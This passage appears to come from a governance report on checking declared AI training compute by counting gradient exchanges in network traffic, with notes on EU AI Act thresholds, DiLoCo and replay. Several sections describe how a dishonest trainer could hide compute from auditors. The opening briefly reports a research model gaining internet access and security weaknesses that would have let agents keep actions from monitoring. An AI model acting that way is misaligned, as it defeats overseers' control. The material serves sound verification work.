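The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely used software* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, and Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

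The smaller training jobs would still have exchanged gradients during the August pause, so an auditor could not have confirmed the pause by checking for a silent network. Traffic might show how many GPUs a job used, but not whether its model was intended for deployment. The auditor would have needed to match every repeating traffic pattern to a job on a list of permitted jobs. Shavit takes the same approach, requiring the developer to show that no forbidden run took place by accounting for the runs it carried out.

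The absence of repeating gradient exchanges would be strong evidence that training on a monitored cluster has stopped completely. Missed steps hardly matter here, because even one hour of training at five seconds per step produces 720 exchanges, and a program that misses one in a thousand will not miss them all. Other traffic might occasionally resemble a gradient exchange, so the auditor could require, say, 20 regular exchanges among the same GPUs before reporting a training job. Models that only answer questions can also produce regular traffic between pipeline stages, but they do not need to combine gradients.

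Gaps in the recording matter much more. A recorder that works 99.9% of the time would be off for about 16 minutes during an 11-day pause, long enough for 190 five-second steps. The auditor should therefore report no steps in the recorded traffic and at most 190 in the gaps. This conclusion applies only to jobs whose gradients cross a monitored link. Both pauses also involved reinforcement learning, which the June 2026 design does not yet cover.

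The taps would have to be in place before the pause begins. OpenAI disclosed on October 23 that it had resumed training on October 1. An auditor called in after the disclosure could have checked the pause only if someone had kept trustworthy flow records from September.

There appears to be no published outside check of whether training stopped during either pause. The public has only OpenAI's own account of the dates and extent of both pauses. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published findings about OpenAI's internal systems on October 22, but these came from a pilot review earlier in the year and concerned security weaknesses. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The two organisations said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

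## What does a step count say about the compute used?

Legal thresholds for AI training usually refer to compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, rather than steps. To calculate compute from a step count, an auditor also needs to know how much data each step processed and how large the model was.

### From steps to operations

For a dense language model, the usual estimate of training compute is

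$$C \approx 6\,P\,D = 6\,P\,S\,T$$

where *P* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens, *S* the number of steps and *T* the number of tokens per step. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain the factor of six. Each token costs about two operations per weight in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass.

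In the 512-GPU example, 16 copies of the model each process 32 micro-batches of 4,096 tokens per step, or about 2.1 million tokens in total. Over 100,000 steps, the run processes 210 billion tokens. Training a model with 70 billion weights on that many tokens takes about 8.8 × 10²² operations.

The formula leaves out the part of the attention calculation that grows with sequence length, but the error is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations from the formula with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

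A wrong figure for the tokens per step can hide much more compute than a small number of undetected steps. Suppose the trainer declares 32 micro-batches per step but runs 64. Each step then processes 4.2 million tokens, and the run takes about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, twice the declared amount. Each data-parallel group still performs 2 million all-reduces and each GPU still sends 820 TB of gradients, so the auditor still counts 100,000 steps. An auditor who can reliably detect 200 hidden steps, or 0.2% of the run, would therefore miss a doubling of the compute.

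Enlarging the batch usually improves a model less than spreading the same amount of data over more steps, but it uses just as much compute. A trainer could therefore cross a legal compute threshold by using larger batches, without adding a step.

For the same reason, a limit on steps cannot replace a limit on compute unless it also fixes the batch size. Training a model with 405 billion weights reaches 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, after about 4.1 trillion tokens. That takes about a million steps with batches of 4 million tokens, but about 257,000 with batches of 16 million.

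### Estimating tokens and weights from traffic

An auditor can recover some of the missing figures from other traffic. The method below is derived from the traffic patterns of a training step, and nobody appears to have tested it in an audit.

Pipeline messages are the most useful evidence because they carry activations, whose size grows with the number of tokens. An auditor can count the messages per step to find how many micro-batches the trainer ran. An auditor who also knows the hidden size can calculate from the message size how many tokens each micro-batch contained.

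The auditor can also skip the micro-batches and add up everything that all the copies send forward across one boundary between pipeline stages. If that total is *A* bytes, the hidden size is *h* and each number takes *q* bytes, the number of tokens is

$$D = \frac{A}{q\,h}$$

In the example, *A* is about 3,440 TB, which gives 210 billion tokens. If the trainer secretly ran 64 micro-batches per step, *A* would double to about 6,870 TB. The step count would not change, but the token estimate would rise to 420 billion.

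An auditor can calculate the number of weights from the gradient volume only if they know the bytes per gradient. The 8.2 GB that each GPU sends per step fits the true count of 70 billion weights at two bytes per gradient, but it also fits 35 billion at four bytes or 140 billion at one. The auditor can get an upper bound on the number of weights that received gradients by assuming the smallest number format that the trainer could plausibly use.

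This bound may not cover frozen weights, which the trainer uses but does not update. They produce no gradients, but according to Erben and colleagues they still require four operations per token instead of six. Trainers rarely freeze weights in pre-training but often do in fine-tuning.

For a mixture-of-experts model, an auditor could instead overestimate the compute by counting all the weights, because the model uses only some of them for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the example of Kimi K2, which has about 1 trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion per token. Putting all 1 trillion into the formula would overestimate the compute about thirtyfold.

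| Quantity | Evidence in the traffic | What the auditor still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | gradient exchanges | how many exchanges each step produces |
| Micro-batches per step | number of pipeline messages | whether the pipeline schedule is interleaved |
| Tokens per micro-batch | size of pipeline messages | the hidden size and the bytes per activation |
| Weights | volume of gradients | the bytes per gradient, how the network combines gradients, and how many weights each token uses |

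Most of the entries in the last column come from the declared training record, and a trainer could choose false values that are consistent with each other. Suppose it declares a hidden size of 16,384 instead of 8,192. The auditor would then calculate half the true number of tokens. With 80 layers, a model that wide would have about four times as many weights, so the gradient volume would not match the record. But if the trainer also declares 20 layers instead of 80, the number of weights stays at about 70 billion. The main gradient and pipeline volumes then both match the record, and the calculated compute is half the real amount.

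The tensor-parallel exchanges would reveal the true number of layers, but they stay inside the servers. In some models, the first and last pipeline stages also combine gradients for the embedding table. The size of that exchange depends on the hidden size and the vocabulary size, so the trainer would have to misstate the vocabulary size too. For other models, the auditor would need to confirm the hidden size without relying on traffic, for example by inspecting a weight matrix.

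### Layouts that hide the tokens

Weights and gradients are the same size however many tokens the trainer uses to compute them, so a layout that sends only these between servers hides some or all of the information about tokens.

Compute per step is hardest to infer from network traffic under plain data parallelism. Suppose a smaller model fits in one server, and each of 64 servers trains its own copy. The servers add up gradients over eight micro-batches and then exchange the totals. If they used 80 micro-batches instead, the network would carry the same gradient exchange at the end of each step, and the only visible difference would be a longer wait between exchanges. The same is true if the trainer divides only the optimizer's data among the GPUs.

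In fully sharded training, the number of micro-batches can usually be counted from network traffic, because the GPUs gather each layer's weights again for each micro-batch. The number of tokens in a micro-batch can't be determined this way. A trainer that put two sequences into each micro-batch instead of one would double the compute without changing the number or size of the exchanges. GPU memory limits how many sequences fit in a micro-batch.

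The traffic that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use to count steps is therefore sometimes of little help in estimating compute. Of the three layouts they name, pipeline parallelism and tensor parallelism across servers send activations over the network, but sharded data parallelism by itself does not.

### A ceiling from the hardware

Whatever the layout, a cluster cannot perform more operations than its processors can handle in the available time. With *N* processors, a peak rate of *H* operations per second and a run of *L* seconds,

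$$C = N\,H\,L\,U \leq N\,H\,L$$

where *U* is the utilisation, the fraction of the peak rate that the processors actually achieve. The auditor can get *N* from an inspection, *H* from the manufacturer's data sheet and *L* from the traffic.

If the 512 GPUs are NVIDIA H100s, each has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. At five seconds per step, the run lasts 500,000 seconds, so the GPUs could perform at most about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. The declared 8.8 × 10²² operations are 35% of that maximum. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically achieves 20–60% utilisation, so the declaration is plausible.

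The ceiling also gives the auditor some chance of noticing the hidden micro-batches. With 64 micro-batches instead of 32, a step in the example would take about 9.5 seconds, because the computing time doubles while the half-second gradient exchange stays the same. The run would last 11 days instead of six. A trainer who claimed 32 micro-batches would have to explain the longer steps by claiming a utilisation of only 18%, just below the usual range.

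A more efficient trainer could under-declare its compute more easily. If its processors achieved 50% utilization, it could declare half its compute and claim 25% utilization, which looks normal. Across the typical range of utilization, the same hardware and time are consistent with amounts of compute that differ by up to a factor of three.

Processors typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an auditor who cannot rule out 8-bit training has to double the ceiling in the example, to about 5.1 × 10²³.

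Electricity use could provide another rough check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests converting a data centre's energy use into an approximate number of operations, but warns that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. If each of the 512 GPUs drew 700 watts throughout the run, together they would use about 50 megawatt-hours. GPUs draw less power when waiting than when computing, so a meter could help test a claim of unusually low utilisation, though it would not show which model the cluster was training.

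### Larger models and undeclared data

Counting steps does not detect a wider model, a deeper model or extra training data, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a separate check for each.

A wider model has larger weight matrices. Before training, the trainer publishes a fingerprint of the initial weights, which depends on the shape of each matrix. The auditor can then choose a position and ask for the weight there, along with the hashes that connect it to the fingerprint. If the matrix is wider than declared, the weight is in a different place and the hashes do not match. The authors say one such request is enough. It would also settle the hidden size in the 512-GPU example, provided the cluster actually trained the fingerprinted weights.

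If the trainer runs a deeper model than declared, the published fingerprints end at the last declared layer but the real computation continues, so the activations and gradients at that point do not match the declared model. According to the paper, traffic between servers would also grow in proportion to the number of layers. In the 512-GPU example, this is roughly true of gradients but not of pipeline messages. Going from 80 to 100 layers would raise each GPU's gradient traffic from 8.2 GB to about 10 GB per step but leave the pipeline messages unchanged. An auditor who only counted steps would miss this increase, though one who measured traffic volume might notice it.

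To detect extra data, the auditor asks the trainer to reveal randomly chosen training inputs and checks whether they belong to the dataset it fingerprinted before the run. If the trainer uses *α* times as much data as declared, a single check has a 1/*α* chance of finding only declared data. With *Q* independent checks, the chance of detecting the extra data is

$$P(\text{detection}) = 1-\alpha^{-Q}$$

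Two checks give a 99% chance of catching a trainer that used ten times the declared data. The same chance requires seven checks if the trainer used twice the declared data, and 49 if it used 10% more than declared.

This formula assumes that undeclared data can appear among the inputs the auditor checks. But a trainer could add 32 undeclared micro-batches to each step and publish fingerprints only for the 32 declared ones. Every input the auditor requested would then belong to the declared dataset. The extra data would still change the gradient, so the auditor could detect it by replaying the step or obtaining a proof of the step's computation. If the model runs as a pipeline, the extra micro-batches would also produce extra messages visible in the traffic.

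### What counts as compute under EU law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The trainer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its risks. In the United States, a federal executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until it was revoked in 2025, and California and New York have since adopted the same threshold in state law. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that both the Act and the order relied on trainers to report their own compute.

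The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow trainers to estimate their compute with the formula based on weights and tokens, the one based on hardware, or any other method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Trainers must document their assumptions and count all operations equally, whatever the number format.

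A 30% margin is large compared with the error in a good step count. A trainer that reported 8 × 10²⁴ operations could have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, and still met the accuracy requirement. Reducing the counting error from 1% to 0.2% would make little difference, and the auditor would gain more from a better estimate of tokens per step.

The AI Act's threshold also applies to cumulative compute, which can include much more than the main training run. Some of that work involves no gradient exchanges. Gradient exchanges also occur in some work that does not count towards the total.

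| Activity | Included in the EU total? | Does it add gradient exchanges? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | yes | yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | yes, including discarded samples | no |
| Training a separate reward model | not required | yes |
| Research experiments that only teach the staff something | not required | yes, if they train a model across servers |
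| Recomputing activations to save memory | not required | no |

If a trainer generates 100 synthetic examples and keeps ten, the Commission's guidelines require it to count the computation for all 100. Counting gradient exchanges would reveal none of that work. Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out the generation of reusable synthetic data, partly because its origin is hard to audit, though they acknowledged that the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

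If the GPUs recompute the entire forward pass during the backward pass, they perform about eight operations per weight and token instead of six. An auditor who estimated compute from how busy the GPUs were would then overestimate the legally relevant compute by about a third.

It is less clear whether to count steps that a cluster runs again after a crash. The Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and steps whose results were lost in the crash arguably did not. Erben and colleagues likewise leave out discarded branches. On that reading, the auditor has to subtract the lost steps before calculating the compute.

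### How a regulator could check the estimate

Erben and colleagues propose that regulators compare estimates made by different methods. A difference of more than a factor of ten between the estimate from weights and tokens and the hardware estimate would count as evidence of non-compliance. Smaller differences are hard to interpret, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, the typical difference was a factor of 1.4.

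They also suggest using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure. The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller estimate, so a trainer could benefit from understating just one of them. If the estimates were 4 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵, the result would be 6 × 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold.

The main weakness of this approach is that the trainer supplies the data for both methods. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two cannot detect fraudulent reporting and that direct verification would require access to the hardware. An estimate from independently recorded traffic would help, even if uncertainty about the hidden size or number format left it no more precise than the others. The trainer could understate its micro-batches in both of its own estimates, but it could not change the pipeline messages in the auditor's records.

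### Whether the auditor can obtain network data

EU law gives the regulator more power to request documents than to observe a cluster. Trainers must document the compute, training time and energy they used, and the regulator can ask for these self-reported records.

The European Commission can also evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act and appoint independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* presents the detailed rules, which entered into force on 10 August 2026. When the Commission requests access to a model, it must specify the technical means, tools and components the trainer will use to provide that access, which must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

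That wording does not mention network traffic. The Commission might argue that it needs flow records to check a compute estimate, but the provision concerns access to a model, which does not obviously include the network used to train it. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models under draft* reports that an earlier draft would have let the Commission inspect source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. Even "hosting infrastructure" might mean only the computers that run the finished model for users.

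A right to inspect flow records would also be of little use if nobody had made any, and the power to evaluate a model does not clearly include the power to install monitoring equipment before training begins.

Cloud companies may be a more practical source when the trainer rents its computers. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators get data from these companies on the size and type of customers' workloads, including traffic within and between processors and servers. They consider this technically feasible because cloud companies already collect much of the data for billing and performance monitoring. But they expect the data to give only an upper bound on a training run's compute, since the customer may also have used the cluster for other work.

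The legal obstacles are greater. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need to enforce its law abroad or cooperate with other governments. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest considering a voluntary scheme in which trainers ask their cloud companies for data to support their compute estimates. This scheme would not help where the trainer and the cloud company are closely linked, and a trainer could hide work by dividing it among several cloud companies.

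## When does the traffic not show every step?

An auditor can count steps from traffic only if machines on monitored links communicate in every step. Some ordinary training methods let machines work alone for many steps at a time. Others communicate in every step but make the exchanges smaller, less regular or harder to tell apart. Trainers use these methods to cope with slow connections and failing hardware, so an auditor could encounter any of them in an honest run.

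### Training with occasional synchronisation

In low-communication training, groups of machines train separately for many steps and then combine their results. Douillard and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *DiLoCo* (2023), short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each group, or worker, has its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. One round works like this:

1. All workers start from the same weights.
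2. Each worker takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own data without contacting the others, so the copies drift apart.
3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result, called an outer gradient, has one number per weight and sums up all *H* steps.
4. The workers average their outer gradients, for example with an all-reduce.
5. A second optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights, and every worker starts the next round from the result.

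With *M* workers, shared starting weights $\theta$ and weights $\theta_m$ on worker *m* after its *H* steps, the averaged outer gradient is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m)$$

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and ends the round at 0.90 on one worker and 0.94 on another. The average decrease is 0.08, so a simple second optimizer would set the shared weight to 0.92. DiLoCo's second optimizer also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds.

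Only the averaging requires communication between workers. *AdLoCo* (2025), a paper on a variant with adaptive batch sizes, points out that each worker takes *H* × *T* steps over *T* rounds. With *H* = 100 local steps per round, a run of 100,000 steps has only 1,000 synchronisations, so an auditor who counted each synchronisation as one step would undercount the steps by a factor of 100.

The auditor may still see the local steps, depending on where the taps are. If each copy of the model in the 512-GPU example became a separate worker, the four servers in each worker would still exchange pipeline messages in every local step. An auditor with taps between those servers could count all 100,000 steps from the messages.

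If each worker is instead a group of eight servers and the auditor taps only the cables between groups, the taps miss all the traffic from local steps. The auditor sees only the 1,000 synchronisations, about one every 450 seconds. The same problem arises if each worker fits inside one server or rack.

Each synchronisation carries one number per weight, like an ordinary gradient exchange. The auditor therefore can't tell from the exchanges alone whether the cluster took 100 local steps or one very large step between them.

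If the trainer declares *H*, the auditor can multiply. After *C* synchronisations, the number of steps *S* satisfies

$$HC \leq S < H(C+1)$$

because the run may have stopped partway through a round. Counting errors also become coarser. A program that misses one exchange in a thousand will miss one synchronisation on average in this run, with a standard deviation of about one. Each miss removes 100 steps from the count, so the standard deviation is about 100 steps, compared with 10 when every step has its own exchange.

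The auditor also needs a way to check *H*, and the hardware gives only a loose limit. If the GPUs are H100s and each local step processes the declared 2.1 million tokens across all workers, running 100 steps in 450 seconds implies a utilisation of about 39%. At 60%, the top of the typical range, the same GPUs could run about 155 steps in that time. A trainer could therefore declare 100 local steps and run 150 at a plausible speed.

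The two sides also have to agree on what a step is. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) divide each batch among the workers and count their simultaneous local updates as one step. With eight workers, 100,000 such steps include 800,000 local updates, plus 1,000 updates by the second optimizer. The second optimizer can affect the count even without low communication. Charles and colleagues found that a single worker, with no others to synchronise with, did slightly better when it applied a second-optimizer update every 30 steps. Its ordinary gradient exchanges would still show every step, but a record that counted the extra updates would exceed the traffic count by about 3%.

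### What low communication costs

Charles and colleagues compared the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, of models trained with DiLoCo at *H* = 30 and with ordinary data-parallel training. With eight workers, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher for a model with 35 million weights and 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. At 10 billion weights, it was 0.29% higher with four workers and 0.19% lower with two.

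They also tried intervals of up to 300 steps. Synchronising after every step did worst. Among the other intervals, longer ones raised the loss, though less for larger models. The models a regulator cares most about can therefore probably go longest without synchronising, which makes an auditor's job harder. Longer intervals also save bandwidth. In their simulation of a 405-billion-weight model, data-parallel training needed 126.5 gigabits per second to spend half its time computing, while training with 100 local steps between synchronisations needed only 2 gigabits per second.

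Adding workers harms training more. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), every low-communication method tested fell further behind data-parallel training as the number of workers rose from 1 to 128. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses results from Charles and colleagues to estimate that going from one worker to eight does as much harm as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 workers gives a factor of six, but the underlying data only go up to eight workers.

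### How far trainers have taken it

INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model from the company Prime Intellect, is one of the larger completed examples. According to Epoch AI, the contributors trained it over the internet on a trillion tokens, synchronising once every 100 local steps. They typically computed for 38 minutes and then synchronised for seven. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/170 of the EU's threshold.

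Later projects used larger models. 0G Labs (2026), a competitor, says in a press release that 70 contributors trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights. It also claims to have trained a 107-billion-weight model itself in 2025. But Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, reports that this model was partly trained, on a network that the researchers had slowed to 1 gigabit per second. That training is better evidence that the software runs at that size than that the method can produce a finished model.

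At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pre-training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. The compute used in these decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that decentralised projects will assemble enough processors to catch up this decade, and expects the largest companies to keep building data centres with fast connections.

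These methods limit the damage from hardware failures, which may give large companies another reason to adopt them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. Data-parallel training that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for a version of DiLoCo with eight workers.

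*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The announcement also gives average benchmark scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for conventional training. Douillard calls the system practical for production-level pre-training but does not say that Google has trained a frontier model with it. No developer appears to have announced a frontier run that uses low-communication training.

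### When workers take different numbers of steps

Streaming DiLoCo introduced fragments to avoid sending the whole model at once. Google's newer system divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at every step, so each fragment synchronises once every 24 steps. Because every step again involves an exchange, an auditor can in principle count the steps.

Step counts are harder to check here because the workers no longer train in lockstep. Each one trains at its own speed and exchanges fragments with a central program, the syncer. The syncer keeps a global step count and can continue even if only one worker has reported. When training ends, the workers have therefore taken different numbers of steps.

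In one experiment with two generations of Google's chips, the slowest workers trailed the fastest by 18%. If the fastest worker in such a run took 100,000 steps, the slowest took about 82,000. The global count doesn't establish the number of steps either, because it depends on how long the syncer waits. When the researchers let the syncer continue as soon as one worker had reported, it synchronised much more often than when it waited briefly for others, so the same amount of training could produce different global counts.

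Each worker still sends the syncer a status message at every local step, with its own step number. An auditor could tap that connection and count the messages without trusting the numbers in them, though nobody appears to have tried this. The auditor could also tap the connections inside a worker and count its gradient exchanges, because each worker runs as a smaller data-parallel job.

Workers can also join or leave during the run. The researchers started with four workers and temporarily added up to 12 more, to imitate spare capacity that becomes available at night. If a worker fails, the others continue, and it can copy the current weights from one of them when it returns. The auditor would need a step count and a list of absences for each worker, rather than a single list of restarts for the whole cluster.

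Other variants make it harder to identify a round. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronisation with approximate mixing, so the copies stay slightly different. It mixes the previous round's weights in the background and the latest outer gradients in a separate operation. An auditor who didn't know this could count one round as two. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) treats synchronisations as events that a scheduler can fit around other work on shared machines. The intervals between synchronisations would then vary, so an auditor couldn't detect missing ones by looking for gaps in a regular pattern.

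### Compressed and overlapping exchanges

Compression makes each exchange smaller but doesn't remove it. Trainers can use fewer bits per number, as in INTELLECT-1 (eight bits) and Streaming DiLoCo (four bits). They can also send only some of the numbers, usually the largest, and save the rest for a later exchange.

In the 512-GPU example, each GPU sends 8.2 GB of 16-bit gradients per step. Using four-bit numbers would reduce this to about 2.1 GB, and also sending only a quarter of the gradients would reduce it to about 0.5 GB, plus data identifying which ones were sent. The auditor could still count 100,000 exchanges. But an auditor who assumed two bytes per gradient and no omissions would estimate that the model had 4.4 billion weights, not 70 billion.

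Some methods hold back small changes until they add up to a significant one, so the volume of traffic may also vary from step to step. The auditor could then no longer assume that an exchange half the usual size is part of a larger exchange that was split.

A trainer can start the next computation before an exchange finishes and apply the exchange's result later. This overlap removes the pauses that mark where a step ends. Epoch AI suggests that INTELLECT-1 could have overlapped much of its seven-minute synchronisation with computation. The traffic would look more like a steady stream than a burst if it were spread over the following 38 minutes.

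Google's newer system allows two steps for each exchange, so two fragments are usually in transit at once. The auditor could separate them by connection or size, or divide the total traffic by the volume of one fragment. To do that, the auditor needs to know how the trainer divided the model, how it compressed the fragments and when it sent them.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Traffic between the experts, the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model, varies with the text, but the GPUs still have to combine their gradients before each update, and those exchanges mark the steps. In the system on which NVIDIA trained the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek-V3, the expert traffic stays inside a rack of 72 GPUs and the gradients travel between racks. A tap between racks would therefore record the gradient exchanges but not the unpredictable expert traffic.

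Gradient exchanges can be more complicated in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one. GPUs exchange each expert's gradients only with other GPUs that hold the same expert, but they exchange gradients for the shared parts of the model with a larger group. An auditor who counted these two kinds of exchange as separate steps would double the step count.

Trainers also have more reason to synchronise rarely with large mixture-of-experts models, which have many gradients to send but do relatively little computation per token. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, training DeepSeek-V3 with data parallelism required about 324 gigabits per second to spend half the time computing, compared with 4.3 gigabits per second when there were 100 local steps between synchronisations.

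### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the trainer updates the weights to make a model's better attempts at a problem more likely. Generating the attempts takes up much of the run and requires no gradient exchange.

According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, also from Prime Intellect, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. Even a perfect count of gradient exchanges would therefore cover only about a fifth of the computing.

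The updates also come at irregular intervals. INTELLECT-2 discarded groups of attempts that gave no useful signal, so the time needed to fill a batch could vary. In asynchronous versions, the generating machines keep working with weights that are often two to five updates old. An auditor can't estimate the number of updates from the length of the run, but can count the gradient exchanges one by one if the update runs on more than one monitored server.

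The generating machines also need new weights from time to time. For a model with 32 billion two-byte weights, a full copy is 64 GB, large enough to stand out from other traffic. These transfers could help check the count if the trainer declares how many updates separate them. Some trainers also make several updates from one batch of attempts, so the trainer has to declare whether a step is a batch or an update.

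Generating the attempts produces little distinctive traffic, because it resembles answering users. The auditor would need separate records of how many attempts the trainer generated and discarded.

### Runs across several sites

Training at more than one site can still involve frequent synchronisation. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a 340-billion-weight model, on 3,072 GPUs in one data centre and then in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Training across two sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, with communication within and between the sites overlapping.

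Electricity supply is a strong reason for large companies to divide a run this way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical network of sites with 4,800 kilometres of fibre and more than 10 gigawatts of power. The network could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 100 times as many as were used to train Grok 4, in about 100 days.

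If the sites combine gradients at every step, taps on the links between them could be enough to count all the steps in the run. The auditor should count each exchange once, even though taps at both ends record it. If two sites take part in the same 100,000 joint steps, the total is 100,000, not 200,000.

If the sites use DiLoCo, the auditor also needs taps inside each one.

### What the bandwidth-limit study implies for counting

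Researchers have also used network traffic for the easier task of detecting whether any large training is taking place. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, tested a cap on the bandwidth between servers that would allow inference (running a finished model) but make large-scale training impractical.

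Training has to move far more data than inference. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, the gradients for one step take up about 1.3 TB. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training with ten-second steps needs roughly 10¹¹ bytes per second between servers. They estimate about 10⁶ bytes per second for inference, which only has to receive questions and return answers.

The test used two servers with two GPUs each, connected by a 100-gigabit link. Ordinary training of an 8-billion-weight model and a small mixture-of-experts model averaged 2 to 3 GB per second. Text generation used about 10 KB per second. Image generation produced the most traffic of any kind of inference, peaking at about 700 KB per second, still under the proposed limit of 1 MB per second.

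Training the 8-billion-weight model with DiLoCo and 500 local steps per synchronisation cut total traffic between the servers from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The steady stream became occasional spikes of 0.15 to 0.2 GB per second, which were still far above the limit, so the monitor detected the training.

A hard cap of 1 MB per second would also have slowed training severely. One set of 16-bit outer gradients for this model is 16 GB, which would take about four and a half hours to send. If each local step took five seconds, the servers would compute for 42 minutes and then wait hours for the transfer to finish.

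This is good evidence that basic DiLoCo doesn't make training look like inference, at least on a small cluster. The spikes show that training is happening, but each one represents 500 steps, so they don't help much with counting. The gap between training and inference traffic also narrows as communication falls. Dividing the estimated training traffic for DeepSeek-R1 by 500 leaves 2 × 10⁸ bytes per second, about 200 times the inference figure instead of 100,000 times. Compression would narrow the gap further.

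The monitor couldn't have counted ordinary steps either. It took a reading every 15 seconds, and the graphs showed five-minute averages, so the bursts from individual steps merged into a flat line. Each reading would cover three five-second steps.

The software ran on the machines under inspection, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". They leave open whether limits would work against reinforcement learning or LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of weights. LoRA training across several servers would still exchange gradients at each step. But if it trained only 1% as many weights as the 70-billion-weight model has, each GPU in the 512-GPU example would send about 82 MB per step instead of 8.2 GB, and the smaller exchange would be easier to overlook among other traffic.

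### What the trainer would have to declare

The table assumes an honest trainer and complete records from the taps. A dishonest trainer could arrange its work so that less of it appears in the monitored traffic. The auditor can use the declarations in the last column to calculate a step count, but still has to check that they are true.

| Training method | What remains visible | Status of the count | Declaration that would restore it |
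|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed gradients | one smaller exchange per step | exact | not needed for the count; the compression method for volume checks |
| Overlapping exchanges | a nearly continuous stream | exact if the auditor can separate the exchanges, otherwise undefined | number, size and schedule of the fragments |
| DiLoCo with taps inside each worker | gradient exchanges or pipeline messages from local steps | exact for each worker | which machines form each worker |
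| DiLoCo with taps only between workers | one synchronisation per *H* steps | lower bound | the value of *H* and any changes to it |
| Workers at different speeds | fragments and status messages to and from the syncer | undefined until both sides choose which steps to count | the global count, and each worker's count and absences |
| Approximate mixing | repeated exchanges between copies that never fully match | lower bound if the auditor can identify the rounds | exchanges per round and local steps between rounds |
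| Mixture-of-experts | gradient exchanges, and sometimes variable expert traffic | exact if gradients cross a tap | which GPUs hold which experts |
| Reinforcement learning | gradient exchanges and transfers of new weights | exact for updates across monitored servers, undefined for generated attempts | updates per batch, and attempts generated and discarded |
| Several sites, synchronising every step | one joint exchange per step on the links between sites | exact | which sites take part and when |

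## What can confirm that the counted steps were the declared training?

A training step leaves the same pattern on the network whatever the model is learning. If a trainer declares 100,000 steps on encyclopedia articles but trains the same model on computer viruses, the messages between servers have the same sizes and timing, so the auditor still counts 100,000 steps.

A matching count is therefore necessary but not sufficient to confirm the declared training. An honest run must produce one, but the match shows only that servers exchanged data of a certain size in a certain order. It doesn't show which text, weights or arithmetic produced the data, and servers could exchange data in that pattern without training anything.

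Even an honest run can include steps that leave the weights unchanged. The company Gensyn trained the model in *OPEN-1B* using software that skipped five updates whenever the gradient was unusually large. This happened twice, so 10 of the 80,957 declared steps made no update. If the GPUs still combined their gradients in those steps, a perfect traffic count would include all 10.

To find out what a step did, the auditor can have it run again.

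### Rerunning steps from stored weights

Replay means repeating selected training steps to see whether they give the recorded result. It usually works like this:

1. During the run, the trainer saves checkpoints and publishes their hashes, along with hashes of the data, code and settings.
2. Once the hashes are public, a random draw selects some steps.
3. The trainer hands over the checkpoint and data for each selected step, and the auditor checks them against the hashes.
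4. The auditor runs the step and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

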